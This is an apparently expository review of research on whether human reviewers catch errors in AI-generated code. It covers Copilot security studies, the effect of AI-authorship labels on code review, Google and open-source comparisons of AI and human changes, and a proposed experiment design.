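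Copilot helped developers write working code, especially on the more complex task, but it did not significantly improve security. Only two developers mentioned security in their prompts. After each task, the researchers asked developers whether their solution was secure, and many didn't recognise that their code was insecure.

This experiment comes closer than the earlier ones to measuring whether professionals notice errors without help. The developers knew that security mattered, and no failing test pointed to the problem. But they were judging code they had just finished, and they may have trusted it more than they would a colleague's pull request. The question also covered the whole solution, so a developer who called it insecure might have found the fault or might just have felt unsure about an unfamiliar library.

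This experiment gives some reason to doubt the common assumption that professionals would catch the errors that students miss, at least in specialised security code. However, the researchers did not require any security knowledge, and some of the developers may have had little.

### Human partners and AI partners

Welter, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*, studied scrutiny by listening to 19 students at Saarland University in Germany as they programmed. Twelve worked in six pairs without AI, and seven worked alone with GitHub Copilot. They had 45 minutes to complete missing functions in a password manager, a Python program of about 400 lines. Partners talked to each other, and the students with Copilot thought aloud.

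The researchers divided the recordings into episodes in which someone needed or shared knowledge, and classified how each episode ended. An episode ended in "assimilation" if the person understood the contribution, and in "trust" if the person accepted it without fully understanding it. The human pairs averaged 35 episodes per session, and the students with Copilot averaged 18. The share of episodes that ended in trust was significantly larger with Copilot, at more than twice the share in human pairs.

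In Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025), Sven Apel, one of the researchers, attributes this to complacency, a tendency to assume that the AI's output is probably good enough. That is plausible, but the students with Copilot also had fewer ways to be critical. Their version offered suggestions but had no chat window, so they had to ask it questions by writing comments in the code, which was more awkward than asking a human partner why they wrote a line.

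The method could also exaggerate the difference. People working in pairs have a reason to say when they have understood something, while someone working alone might understand it and move on without speaking. Because the Copilot users also worked without a human partner, the study doesn't isolate the effect of AI, as an experiment that changed only the label on the code could. The 336 episodes compared in the statistical test came from only 13 sessions, so one or two very trusting students could have had a large influence on the result.

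The study did not measure how many errors the students caught or left in their code. Accepting a line without understanding it adds no error if the line is correct. Copilot also prevented some mistakes by suggesting steps that students might have forgotten, such as the command that saves changes to the database. The pairs understood more of what they accepted, but about one in eight of their episodes ended because they got sidetracked, which almost never happened with Copilot.

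### Which error types have detection rates

The experiments differ in what participants had to do and in what they already knew about the code.

| Study | Participants | Source of errors | Help or warning | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese and colleagues, tampered code | Contractors | Seeded by other contractors | Could run the code | Whether a review mentions the known bug |
| McAleese and colleagues, paired solutions | Contractors | Natural | Knew that one of the two was wrong, couldn't run them | Whether they choose the correct program |
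| Pădurean and colleagues | Students | Seeded and natural | Warning and failed tests | Whether their next response solves the problem |
| Perry and colleagues | Mostly students | Codex, the web or the participant | Knew that the tasks concerned security | Insecure solutions, and belief that they are secure |
| Sandoval and colleagues | Students | Codex or the participant | Basic tests | Weaknesses left in the code |
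| Mousavi and colleagues | Professionals | Copilot or the participant | Knew that security would count | Insecure code, and belief that it is secure |
| Welter and colleagues | Students | Not measured | A partner or Copilot | Acceptance without full understanding |

None of these experiments gives separate human detection rates for off-by-one errors, missed edge cases, misread requirements or hallucinated APIs. McAleese and colleagues measured detection for all seeded bugs together. Pădurean and colleagues report repair rates by task and by whether the bug was seeded or natural, so their 92% combines loops that run one step too far with reversed comparisons and wrong starting values. Students might find some of these errors much more easily than others.

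The figures for security errors are more specific, but they describe what people submitted or accepted. The most detailed is that students accepted 23% of the suggestions containing the use-after-free error, which doesn't show how many of them had recognised it.

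## How AI labels and code complexity change a reviewer's decisions

Participants in most of these experiments knew that a model had written some of the code, and knowing this may have changed how they read it. A provenance label identifies code as written by a human or an AI. Several research teams have measured its effect by showing reviewers the same code with different labels.

### Why researchers change only the label

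Real AI-generated changes may differ from human ones in length, purpose and typical faults, so if reviewers approve fewer of them, they may be reacting to the code or to what they believe about its author. When reviewers see the same code under different labels, any consistent difference in their behaviour must come from the label.

The labels in these studies are often false. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used only human-written code but told participants that a chatbot had generated parts of it. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, attributed model-written patches to a human.

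These experiments can't show whether people catch more errors in AI code than in human code. Human code with an AI label doesn't contain the mistakes a model would make, and it may not look as plausible as generated code. The label also has no effect on people who overlook it or don't believe it.

### Complexity and incorrect suggestions

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a real review decision. On GitHub and similar platforms, someone can answer a reviewer's comment with a concrete revision, which others accept or reject with a single click. The researchers suspected that people rely on such suggestions when the code is hard to understand. They asked 385 participants to review a set of changes and decide whether to accept a proposed revision. The code was of low or high complexity, and a label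 credited the revision to a human or an AI. The experiment was between-subjects, meaning that different groups saw different versions.

Some of the revisions were incorrect. Accepting an incorrect revision is called over-compliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-compliance. For example, deleting the `+ 1` from the page-count function makes the answer right for 100 items but wrong for 95, so a reviewer who accepted that revision would over-comply.

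Participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex (p < .05). The label had no statistically significant effect on their decisions, and it did not significantly change the effect of complexity.

In signal detection theory, over-compliance is a miss and under-compliance is a false alarm. Complexity could cause more misses by making reviewers worse at telling correct revisions from incorrect ones, or by making them more willing to accept any revision. The table shows both possibilities for reviewer A from the earlier example, who accepts 40% of faulty items and rejects 20% of correct ones.

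| Reviewer A | Incorrect revisions accepted | Correct revisions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| On simple code | 40% | 20% |
| On complex code, if worse at telling them apart | 50% | 28% |
| On complex code, if more willing to accept | 50% | 14% |

A rise in over-compliance fits both explanations. The researchers hypothesize that people under mental strain rely on rules of thumb and on whatever suggestion is available, which seems closer to the second explanation. But complex code is also harder to check, so the first probably contributes too.

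The experiment found no significant label effect, but it could easily have missed a reduction of a few percentage points. If half of the participants saw an incorrect revision, and half of those saw it with an AI label, each group had about 96 people. With groups of that size, a true drop in over-compliance from 40% to 35% would produce a significant difference only about one time in nine. The result does make a very large label effect unlikely.

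### Longer reading of code with an AI label

Khojah and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 participants as they reviewed code. The participants worked at 20 software organisations and had an average of seven years' experience. Each reviewed four Python files, averaging 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file and no tests to run. The researchers chose seven pieces of code within the files and rotated the labels, so that each piece had an AI label for some participants but not for others.

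An eye tracker records fixations, which are pauses of more than a fifth of a second on one spot, and saccades, the jumps between them. Total fixation time measures how long someone looked at a piece of code. The researchers used saccade length to measure thoroughness, since short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming.

The AI label increased fixation time by about 39%, with a 95% interval from 9% to 75%. The increase varied greatly between pieces of code and was negligible on the shortest ones. Participants spent about 5 seconds (a third) longer on six lines with nested conditions, and about 15 seconds (60%) longer on a piece of 25 lines. Length alone doesn't explain the pattern, because a simple five-line function took much less time than the six nested lines.

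Saccade length hardly changed (estimate 0.01, interval −0.07 to 0.10). Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on AI-labelled code but were no more thorough.

That conclusion depends heavily on saccade length as a measure. Someone who stops to work out what a condition does may make eye jumps of the same length as someone who reads the line and moves on. The paper cites an earlier eye-tracking study in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs, so the extra seconds may have been useful. The researchers planted faults in all four files, such as wrong variables and missing checks. But they told participants that their performance wouldn't be assessed and did not score who found what, so the experiment can't show whether the label helped.

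The label may also have directed attention to the wrong place. One function in the study sends a web request and combines the caller's headers (settings that accompany the request) with a set of defaults:

```python
all_headers.update(headers)
```

Callers may leave out `headers`, and this line fails when they do. The line is just above the block with the AI label, so a reviewer could study that block for an extra five seconds and still miss the fault.

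The label named an AI as the author, highlighted the code, and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review. Some checked the code against it as if it were a specification, and others read it first to learn what the code was for. Unlabelled code had no prompt, so the prompt and the highlighting, rather than distrust, may explain some of the additional time.

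In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 said they had reviewed labelled and unlabelled code in the same way. The other 12 said they had looked for different things. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and checked readability and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. One test manager, who trusted AI code more than human code, said they paid little attention to it unless they had time to spare, but they spent longer on the two files with AI labels than on the two without.

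### When people knew the source and repaired more

In an earlier experiment, knowing the code's source did improve results. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 people from a university community three Java projects with code from GitHub Copilot. They truthfully told only half of the participants beforehand that Copilot had written the code.

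The errors were between seeded and natural bugs, because the researchers wrote prompts that would lead Copilot to make typical mistakes but left its output unchanged. In one project, a zoo management program, Copilot had to write code that creates a lion from just a name. The code set a feather colour instead of a fur colour and gave the lion the wrong conservation status. A reviewer can spot the first error by knowing what a lion is, but spotting the second requires knowing what default the program's owner wanted.

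Participants had 20 minutes per project to check and repair the code. Those who knew that an AI had written it did better at both. They also searched the code more, used Copilot more often and reported a higher mental workload. Those who hadn't been told often failed to recognise that the code was AI-generated.

Fourteen people per group is a small sample, and the disclosure could have helped in more than one way. It may have made people more suspicious, and it may also have reminded them that Copilot was available and good at this sort of code. Both groups could use Copilot, but the informed group used it more. The task also matters. Tang and colleagues asked people to find and repair problems, so anyone whom the disclosure prompted to search further had a reason and a means to act on what they found. Participants in the experiment by Singh and colleagues had to accept or reject a revision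 that someone else had proposed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats the experiment by Tang and colleagues as strong evidence for disclosure. It also points out that labeling the code did not check it or show that it was defective, which means any benefit came from the additional searching.

### Labels and opinions of the author

Experiments with labels began before language models wrote much code. In 2020, a team led by Yu Huang scanned the brains and tracked the eyes of 37 students as they reviewed pull requests attributed to a man, a woman or a machine. Students accepted the machine's pull requests less often, although Rahman and colleagues describe the association as small. Another 2020 experiment, by Bertram and colleagues, used patches from automatic repair tools and credited some of them to people. Khojah and colleagues report that reviewers in that experiment looked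 less at the code and more at the tests when they thought a patch came from a machine, but their saccades (quick eye movements between points of focus) were about as long as for human-labelled patches. Both experiments presented the machine as working alone, so they did not test how reviewers treat code from a colleague who used an AI assistant.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) tested whether engineers review a colleague's code differently when told that the colleague used AI. 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four snippets, and the description of each change stated whether its author had used AI. Engineers rated authors described as using AI only 0.03 standard deviations less competent, with a 95% interval from 0.13 lower to 0.06 higher. The disclosure also had no detectable effect on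 their ratings of the code or on the number of comments they left.

The same engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when its author had a junior job title, so the experiment could detect bias from a label. Some engineers may have overlooked the sentence about AI, but at least some noticed it. In the optional feedback, 12% of responses to AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 3% of responses to the other code.

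A comment may concern a variable name, so the number of comments doesn't measure how many errors participants found. At first, Butler and colleagues didn't require comments, and some participants left none even on snippets with seeded bugs. The researchers then required at least one comment, but participants could meet that requirement without identifying a bug.

Familiarity with AI may explain why these engineers didn't penalise it. Almost all (97.8%) used AI to write code. Butler and colleagues contrast this with a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who had used AI 9% less competent. That penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners, those who had reviewed more AI pull requests reported a slightly smaller gap in trust, but the relationship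 was at the edge of statistical significance (p = .05).

### Choosing between two security patches

Iannone and colleagues tested whether a label can make people reverse a decision. Their 125 participants were 111 master's students and 14 professionals. The researchers excluded people who did not consent to the use of their data or who failed most of the attention checks, which left 93 participants for the analysis, including all the professionals.

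Each participant examined four real vulnerabilities in Java projects. One resembled the `/safedir` problem, in which a program treats a neighbouring folder as the permitted one because their names start the same way. For each vulnerability, participants compared two patches, one from GPT-4o and one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and chose the one they thought was better. They were then told, falsely, that a human had written one patch and an AI the other, and they could keep their choice or switch.

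| Supposed author of the chosen patch | Students who switched | Professionals who switched | Everyone who switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 of 158 (6.3%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 12 of 186 (6.5%) |
| AI | 30 of 158 (19.0%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 32 of 186 (17.2%) |

The figures are based on individual decisions, and each participant made four. The odds of switching were about three times as high when the chosen patch supposedly came from an AI. Even so, when participants were told that a patch they had chosen was AI-written, they kept it 83% of the time.

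Students accounted for the whole difference. Professionals may also be affected, since two switches out of 28 in each condition are too few to rule out an effect as large as the students'. The statistical test also treats all 372 decisions as independent, although one person who strongly distrusts AI could account for several of the switches. The supposed author was the only new information participants received before they chose again, which may have suggested to them that they should consider it.

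In about 73% of the explanations for their second choice, participants did not mention who had written the patches. In another 36 explanations, about 10%, participants wrote that the source made no difference, and none of them switched their choice. Others said openly that they preferred one source. One student, unsure how well someone had prompted the AI, wrote "I am biased to let the human expert patch through".

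All the patches had passed their tests, and the researchers had checked by hand that each could fix the vulnerability without changing what the program otherwise did. People who switched patches were therefore not making or correcting a mistake. The experiment shows that a label can affect which of two apparently sound patches people prefer, but it did not test whether a label helps them reject a faulty one. If a faulty patch had carried the human label, the same preference would have led people towards it.

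### How distrust, longer reading and unchanged acceptance can coexist

People express much more distrust in surveys than they show in most of these experiments. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 64.9% of practitioners reported less initial trust in AI pull requests than in human ones. Another 24.3% trusted both equally, and 10.9% trusted the AI ones more. Overall, 52.7% reported high or very high initial trust in human pull requests, and 15.5% reported it in AI ones.

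*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found a similar gap for changes that had already passed automated checks. For low-risk cleanup, 86.2% of respondents would accept a human change without further explanation, compared with 73.6% for an AI change. The percentages fit a sample of 239, so the respondents may be the same people, and the result may not be independent support.

Yet in the experiment by Singh and colleagues, an AI label didn't measurably reduce the acceptance of incorrect revisions. One reason may be that survey respondents answered questions about pull requests in general, while participants in the experiment reviewed a particular piece of code. Someone who expects AI code to be worse on average can still judge a particular piece by what it appears to do, so their distrust may have little influence when the code looks right.

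The survey also offered more possible responses. When part of an AI change remained uncertain, practitioners could choose to ask for specific evidence instead of blocking the change, and 28.7% did. Many sceptical reviewers would normally act on their doubts by asking for a further test, which they can't do if they can only accept or reject a revision.

Longer reading doesn't necessarily expose an error either. A reviewer who checks the page-count function with 95 items, feels uneasy about the AI label and checks again with 97 has spent twice as long and learned almost nothing new. Trying exactly 100 items would help. The practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues reported using about as many ways of checking difficult logic for AI changes (2.90 on average) as for human ones (3.03), but for AI changes they reported running or inspecting tests more and relying on the author's reasoning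 less. Khojah and colleagues gave participants no tests, so those who would have run some had little choice but to keep reading.

Reading time also rises when code is hard to understand. In the eye-tracking experiment, the label added the most time on the more complex code. Singh and colleagues found that people accept more incorrect revisions when code is complex. A long review may therefore mean that the reviewer was careful, or that they struggled and eventually gave up.

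Opposite reactions to an AI label can cancel out in an average. Participants in the eye-tracking study disagreed about whether the label was a reason to check the logic more or less. Suppose reviewers accept 40% of incorrect revisions when the label names a human. If an AI label lowers this to 30% for half of them and raises it to 50% for the other half, the average is still 40%, even though the label affected every reviewer.

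## Reviewing AI-generated code compared with reviewing human-written code

Reviewers also miss errors in human-written code, so a low detection rate on AI-generated code doesn't by itself show that AI code is unusually hard to review. We would need to compare it with the detection rate for human-written code.

### How many errors reviewers miss in human-written code

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, tested 32 professionals from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation and 42 advanced students on four small programs with 34 known faults in total. The original programmers had made all 19 faults in two of the programs, and the other two contained a mixture of original and seeded faults.

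Each participant checked three programs, using a different method for each. In code reading, they worked out what the program did without running it and compared this with the specification. In functional testing, they chose inputs from the specification and ran the program. In structural testing, they chose inputs that would run every line.

Code readers found about 54% of the faults, functional testers about 55% and structural testers about 41%. The professionals found the most faults by reading. Their average across all three methods also varied widely from program to program.

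| Program | Known faults | Average number found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| List library | 7 | 5.22 | 75% |
| Text formatter | 9 | 4.19 | 47% |
| Database of references | 12 | 3.41 | 28% |

Some of the faults resemble the boundary errors in generated code. The list library reported a length that was one too small, and the database program accepted three-letter words as keywords when it should have required at least four letters.

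The professionals thought they had found 75% of the faults but had found 50%. Code readers judged their own success most accurately. Across all participants, those who spent longer on a program did not find more faults.

Readers found omissions about as often as other faults, even though they couldn't see the missing lines. Having a specification to compare the code with probably helped. That comparison would be harder for a reviewer who had only a short pull request description.

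A more recent experiment used a format closer to a pull request. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review a Java change of about 140 lines. Of these, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The change let employees buy extra holiday, and one version calculated the price like this:

```java
return numOfDaysToBuy * getVacationPriceMultiplier(employeeLevel) * 10;
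```

The program does not reject a negative number of days, so an employee who "buys" −5 days receives money. The other version allowed SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into an input field. Participants found SQL injection more easily because the code contained a textbook pattern for the attack. After the first review, the researchers told participants that the change contained a vulnerability and let them look again, but 60 of the 146 (41%) still did not find it.

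In a 2013 experiment, none of the 30 developers hired to review a small web application found all seven of its known vulnerabilities. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the difference in how many real ones they reported probably came from how readily they reported a possible problem.

Instructions also affect what reviewers find. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports that reviewers were eight times as likely to detect vulnerabilities when asked to focus on security. The detection rate from a general review therefore isn't a fair baseline for a security review.

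Outside experiments, reviewers spend much of their effort on matters other than wrong results. Mäntylä and Lassenius found in 2009 that about 75% of the defects reviewers identified did not affect the program's visible behavior. Braz and colleagues cite research on Chromium, the open-source browser project, in which only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws.

However, reviewers raise a wide range of security concerns. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) studied 135,560 review comments from the encryption library OpenSSL and the programming language PHP, and found concerns about 35 of 40 categories of weakness. We can't tell from comments alone how many weaknesses the reviewers overlooked.

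These hit rates are not directly comparable with those for AI code, such as the rates of the OpenAI contractors who caught fewer seeded bugs than CriticGPT, because the faults, programs and time limits were all different. In the 1985 experiment, the same professionals found 75% of the faults in one program and 28% in another, so a similar gap between two experiments could have nothing to do with who wrote the code.

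### What changes when a model writes the code

A reviewer of AI-generated code may have no author to ask why the code is written the way it is. The developer who requested the change may know only what it was meant to do. The model that generated the code can also generate an explanation, but if the code is based on a misreading of the request, the explanation may repeat that misreading.

AI-generated changes also tend to be larger. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, August 2026) covers 3.52 million code changes that programmers at Google submitted between April 2025 and April 2026. Google's tools recorded which code came from AI as programmers worked, so the researchers didn't have to guess from the finished code. Their detailed comparisons cover only C++.

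| Median | AI-generated | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 89 | 33 |
| Files changed | 3 | 2 |
| Share of new code | 83% | 60% |
| Lines per function | 11 | 15 |

A reviewer of a typical AI change has 2.7 times as many lines to check as a reviewer of a typical human-written one, although the functions are slightly shorter. In Basili and Selby's experiment, the professionals found the smallest share of faults in the longest program. That program also did a different job from the others, so its length may not have been the cause.

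Reviewers learn from experience which colleagues forget to handle missing data and which test carefully. It is harder to learn the same about AI because the models keep changing. During Google's study, programmers used several generations of models, from simple autocompletion to agents. A habit learned from one model's mistakes may be useless with the next. The quality of the code also depends on the person who instructs the model and edits its output, so it can vary even between changes from the same model.

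Models may also make different mistakes than people do. Tran and colleagues checked the C++ code with static analysers, which search code for known problems without running it. The table compares the number of findings per line.

| Kind of finding | AI rate divided by human rate |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary copying and memory use | 1.39 |
| Risky calculations and number conversions | 1.25 |
| Misused APIs and invalid calls | 0.93 |
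| Missing or invalid starting values | 0.86 |
| Data used after it is gone, or with an unclear owner | 0.71 |
| All correctness and safety findings | 0.94 |

A reviewer used to looking for the mistakes people make in C++ might spend too much time on data ownership and too little on number conversions when reviewing AI-generated code. But the differences are moderate, and most kinds of finding occurred in both human-written and AI-generated code.

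The overall figure of 0.94 compares findings per line, so a typical AI change, with 2.7 times as many lines, would have about 2.5 times as many findings as a human-written one. API misuse made up 91% of the findings in this group, so the figure is weak evidence about other errors. Static analysers would also miss most of the logic errors described earlier. The researchers analysed code that programmers submitted after review, so reviewers had already had a chance to get problems fixed.

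### More objections but fewer reverts

Google's data also cover what happened to the changes during and after review. A blocking thread is a reviewer's objection that the author must resolve before submitting the code. A sanitizer checks a running program for problems such as memory errors. Reverting a change means undoing it.

| Outcome | AI-generated changes relative to human ones |
|---|---|
| Blocking threads | 1.92 |
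| All review comments | 1.39 |
| Time until merged | 1.19 |
| Build failures | about 1.3 |
| Sanitizer findings | about 1.3 |
| Reverts | about 0.9 |

Reviewers raised almost twice as many blocking objections to AI changes as to human-written ones. They may have found more errors, trusted the code less or had more code to comment on. The typical AI change had 2.7 times as many lines, so by this rough measure reviewers objected less often per line. They may have been just as careful, because one objection can cover a whole function and repetitive code may need fewer comments.

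Tran and colleagues conclude from the low revert rate that automated checks and reviewers catch fatal errors before the code goes into use, or immediately afterwards. That is plausible for crashes, but the argument is much weaker for subtle errors. Before anyone reverts a change, someone has to notice the problem, trace it to that change and decide that undoing the change is better than correcting it. If users complained about an empty eleventh page, a programmer would probably correct the formula and leave everything else in place.

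An invented example shows how programmers could revert AI changes less often than human changes even if the AI changes contain more errors. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 human changes cause an obvious breakage and 40 contain a subtle error, while 17 of every 1,000 AI changes cause an obvious breakage and 60 contain a subtle error. If programmers revert 90% of the obvious breakages but only 5% of the subtle errors, they will revert 20 human changes and about 18 AI changes. The AI revert rate is then about 0.9 times the human rate, as at Google, although the AI changes contain 50% more subtle errors.

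Large changes may also be harder to undo, especially if other code already depends on them. New code might have few users at first, which gives its errors less chance to appear. The revert rate could therefore be low for reasons unrelated to correctness. Programmers can also revert a correct change, for example because they released it too early.

Google's study found a problem that did not lead to more reverts. Over the year, the compute used by functions written mostly by AI rose to about 1.31 times its starting level, compared with 1.25 times for functions written mostly by people. Memory use also grew faster in the mostly AI-written functions. A function that copies data unnecessarily still returns the right answer, so people are unlikely to notice the waste in any single change.

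The researchers also checked whether inefficient AI code was less likely to survive longer reviews or reviews with more rounds of revision, and found no clear correlation. This result concerns efficiency rather than correctness, but it's another reason not to treat a review's length as a measure of what the reviewer caught.

The study is observational and compares changes that programmers chose to make with or without AI. Programmers may give AI the routine work and keep the difficult work, which would make AI code look better. They may also use AI more in unfamiliar code, which would make its code look worse. Programmers edited or discarded much of the generated text before submitting their changes, so the comparison covers AI code that had already passed its user's check.

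Tran and colleagues compared some results within groups of similar changes, but they say the review and revert comparisons in the table are unadjusted. They also couldn't separate newer models from older ones. The figures cover one year at Google, and we can't tell from them what would have happened if people had written the same changes without AI.

### AI commits and later bug fixes

Researchers can also look for missed errors by working backwards from bug fixes. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (June 2026), Khosravani and Mockus published a census of AI agents in more than 180 million code repositories. They identified agents' commits (saved sets of changes) from traces such as account names and standard messages. For three agents, they then looked at human commits that fixed bugs and checked whether an agent had made the previous commit to the same file.

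Suppose an agent made 30% of a project's commits. If its commits had no special connection with bugs, we might expect about 30% of human bug fixes to follow one of them. If only 10% do, the ratio of observed to expected fixes is 0.33.

| Agent | Bug fixes following an AI commit, relative to expectation | Revert rate relative to human commits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| OpenHands | 0.38 | 1.34 |
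| Aider | 0.56 | 0.18 |

Commits from all three agents came before bug fixes less often than expected. Khosravani and Mockus take this as evidence that AI commits don't systematically introduce more defects, but they note that a commit coming before a bug fix doesn't prove it caused the bug. The revert rates are less consistent, since people reverted OpenHands commits more often than human ones.

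The low ratios may partly result from the method, which counts only bug fixes by people and so misses any error that an agent later corrects. This could matter a lot, because 55.4% of Claude Code's commit messages mentioned fixing bugs, compared with 41.8% of human commit messages in the same projects. Developers who use an agent to write code may well ask it to fix the code too.

The ratio would also be too low if it covered a project's whole history. Suppose people make 800 commits before an agent arrives, and then people and the agent make 200 each. The agent has made 17% of all commits. If one human commit in ten fixes a bug, there are 80 fixes before the agent arrives and 20 afterwards. Even if the agent's code is exactly as faulty as human code, only about 10 of the 100 fixes will follow an AI commit. The ratio is then 0.6 because the first 80 fixes came before any AI commit.

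Khosravani and Mockus checked their method on 357 pairs of bug fixes and files by also tracing the individual lines that each fix changed. The two methods agreed in 99% of cases on whether a person or an AI had made the earlier change. This is limited evidence that their method can identify AI changes, because the line-by-line method attributed only 1.1% of the earlier changes to AI. Labeling every change as human would also have matched it about 99% of the time.

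In both the census and Google's study, AI code doesn't seem to cause a large increase in the failures people notice after merging. Both leave out errors that nobody has noticed yet, and a subtle error can remain in a program for years. Since most of the AI commits were recent, people had less time to find the errors in them.

### Static analysis of more than 500,000 functions

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared human and AI versions of 507,044 functions in Python and Java. The human versions came from public GitHub projects and the ChatGPT versions from an existing dataset. The researchers had two other models write new versions from each function's description, name and parameters. They ran static analysers on every version. The table shows the share of functions with at least one general defect or security weakness.

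| Author | Python defects | Python security | Java defects | Java security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 55.5% | 5.6% | 34.3% | 3.0% |
| ChatGPT | 38.7% | 8.0% | 35.3% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61.0% | 8.0% | 69.9% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.5% | 5.7% | 27.2% | 6.1% |

Human code had the fewest functions with security weaknesses in both languages. For general defects, which authors did best and worst depended on the language. The models are old, and the ChatGPT code came from GPT-3.5 in April 2023, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often current models make such mistakes.

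A "defect" here means that the code breaks one of the analyser's rules, which may not make the program wrong. Nearly half of the defects in the human-written Python code came from one rule, which discourages using parts of a program that its author meant to be internal. Experienced programmers often break that rule on purpose.

Another common finding can point to a real error. All three models often wrote Python functions that accepted an input and never used it, as in this example:

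```python
def read_lines(path, encoding):
    with open(path) as f:
        return f.readlines()
```

The caller can specify an encoding, which determines how the file represents letters and symbols, but the function ignores it. The function works if the file uses the computer's default encoding and may garble the text otherwise. An analyser can report the unused input, but it would not report the `+ 1` in the page-count function, because that function uses all its inputs.

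Egli and Balebako (2026) argue in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* that the comparison was unfair because people and models started with different tasks. The models received a description and the first line of a function that already existed. People had written theirs as part of a larger project. Many of the projects were popular, so other programmers may have reviewed and corrected the human code over several years, while the AI code came straight from the model.

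The comparison also depends on whether defects are counted per function or per line. Qwen's code had 1.3 times as many defects per function as the human Python code but nearly four times as many per line, because its functions averaged fewer than 5 lines and the human ones about 13. The rate per line might matter more to a reviewer who has to read a change of a fixed length, and the rate per function to someone who needs a particular function.

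Code can have fewer bugs flagged by an analyser and still fail more tests. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues, 2025) compared human solutions to programming problems with solutions from GPT-4o, an older model. The analyser flagged fewer bugs overall in the AI solutions, but the human solutions passed their tests more often. One set of AI solutions passed on the first attempt only 86% of the time, even though the prompts included sample solutions.

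Companies that sell AI review tools also publish counts of the comments their tools make on AI-generated and human-written changes. These counts are weaker evidence than the studies above because a comment may be wrong or trivial, and larger changes usually get more comments. The companies also choose what their tools report and benefit if customers believe AI code needs more review.

### How to test the same fault in both kinds of code

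Even a perfect count of the errors left in finished code wouldn't show how well people reviewed it. Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 100 errors in human-written code and 20 of 60 errors in AI-generated code. In both cases 40 errors remain, but the reviewers caught 60% of the errors in the human-written code and only 33% of those in the AI-generated code. To calculate these rates, researchers need to know which errors were there before the review.

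Researchers could start by giving the same tasks to several programmers and several current models. With only one programmer, the experiment might measure that person's habits. Egli and Balebako recommend giving people and models identical instructions, running their code in the same environment, and checking that the code works before comparing its security. Researchers would then keep only correct solutions and put the same fault into a human and an AI solution to each task.

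For the page-count task, a programmer's version with the fault might look like this:

```python
def npages(n, per):
    return n // per + 1   # last page may be short
```

A model's version might look like this:

```python
def calculate_page_count(total_items: int, page_size: int) -> int:
    """Return the number of pages needed to display all items."""
    if page_size <= 0:
        raise ValueError("page_size must be positive")
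    return total_items // page_size + 1
```

Both functions return one page too many when the last page is full. The longer version might reassure a reviewer because it checks for an invalid page size, but its clearer names could make the fault easier to find. Real solutions would be better for a study than these invented ones, because researchers who write "AI-style" code may exaggerate the features they expect to matter.

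Each reviewer would see only one version of each task, and half of the solutions would be correct. The reviewers wouldn't know whether a human or an AI had written the code, since a label could change their behaviour. A response would count as a hit only if the reviewer identified the fault or gave an input that triggers it. The researchers could calculate sensitivity (d') and the threshold for objecting (c) separately for human and AI code.

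If the AI solutions are longer than the human ones, reviewers may miss more faults in them because there is more to read. The researchers could compare solutions of similar length to measure the effect of style. They could then compare solutions of typical length to reflect what reviewers would face at work, and the results might well differ.

The experiment would need about 390 decisions on faulty human code and 390 on faulty AI code to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 50% to 40%, if all the decisions were independent. If each person reviewed eight solutions, two of them faulty human code and two faulty AI code, it would need about 195 people. This is more than the 146 in the holiday experiment, but fewer than half of the 447 engineers in the Microsoft study of AI disclosure.

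Using identical faults has a drawback, because people and models may not make the same mistakes. The researchers could collect natural errors from both and put each one into human and AI code, to see whether reviewers had more trouble with the models' errors or with the code around them. This would work for a wrong comparison or a missing check, but would be difficult for a misread requirement. If a model calculates the wrong circle, the misunderstanding may affect every line, and it may be impossible to transfer the error without the whole solution.

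## What helps reviewers find more errors

Review aids can describe what the code should do, point to a suspicious line, show what the program does when it runs, or provide a second opinion. Several have helped reviewers work faster or comment more without clearly increasing the number of serious errors they found.

### A statement of intent

Reviewers who don't know what the code is for can't recognise a misread requirement. A clear specification may be the best defence against errors such as the wrong permission on Django's "Save as new" button, but the evidence is indirect. In Basili and Selby's experiment, every code reader had a specification, so we can't tell how much it helped.

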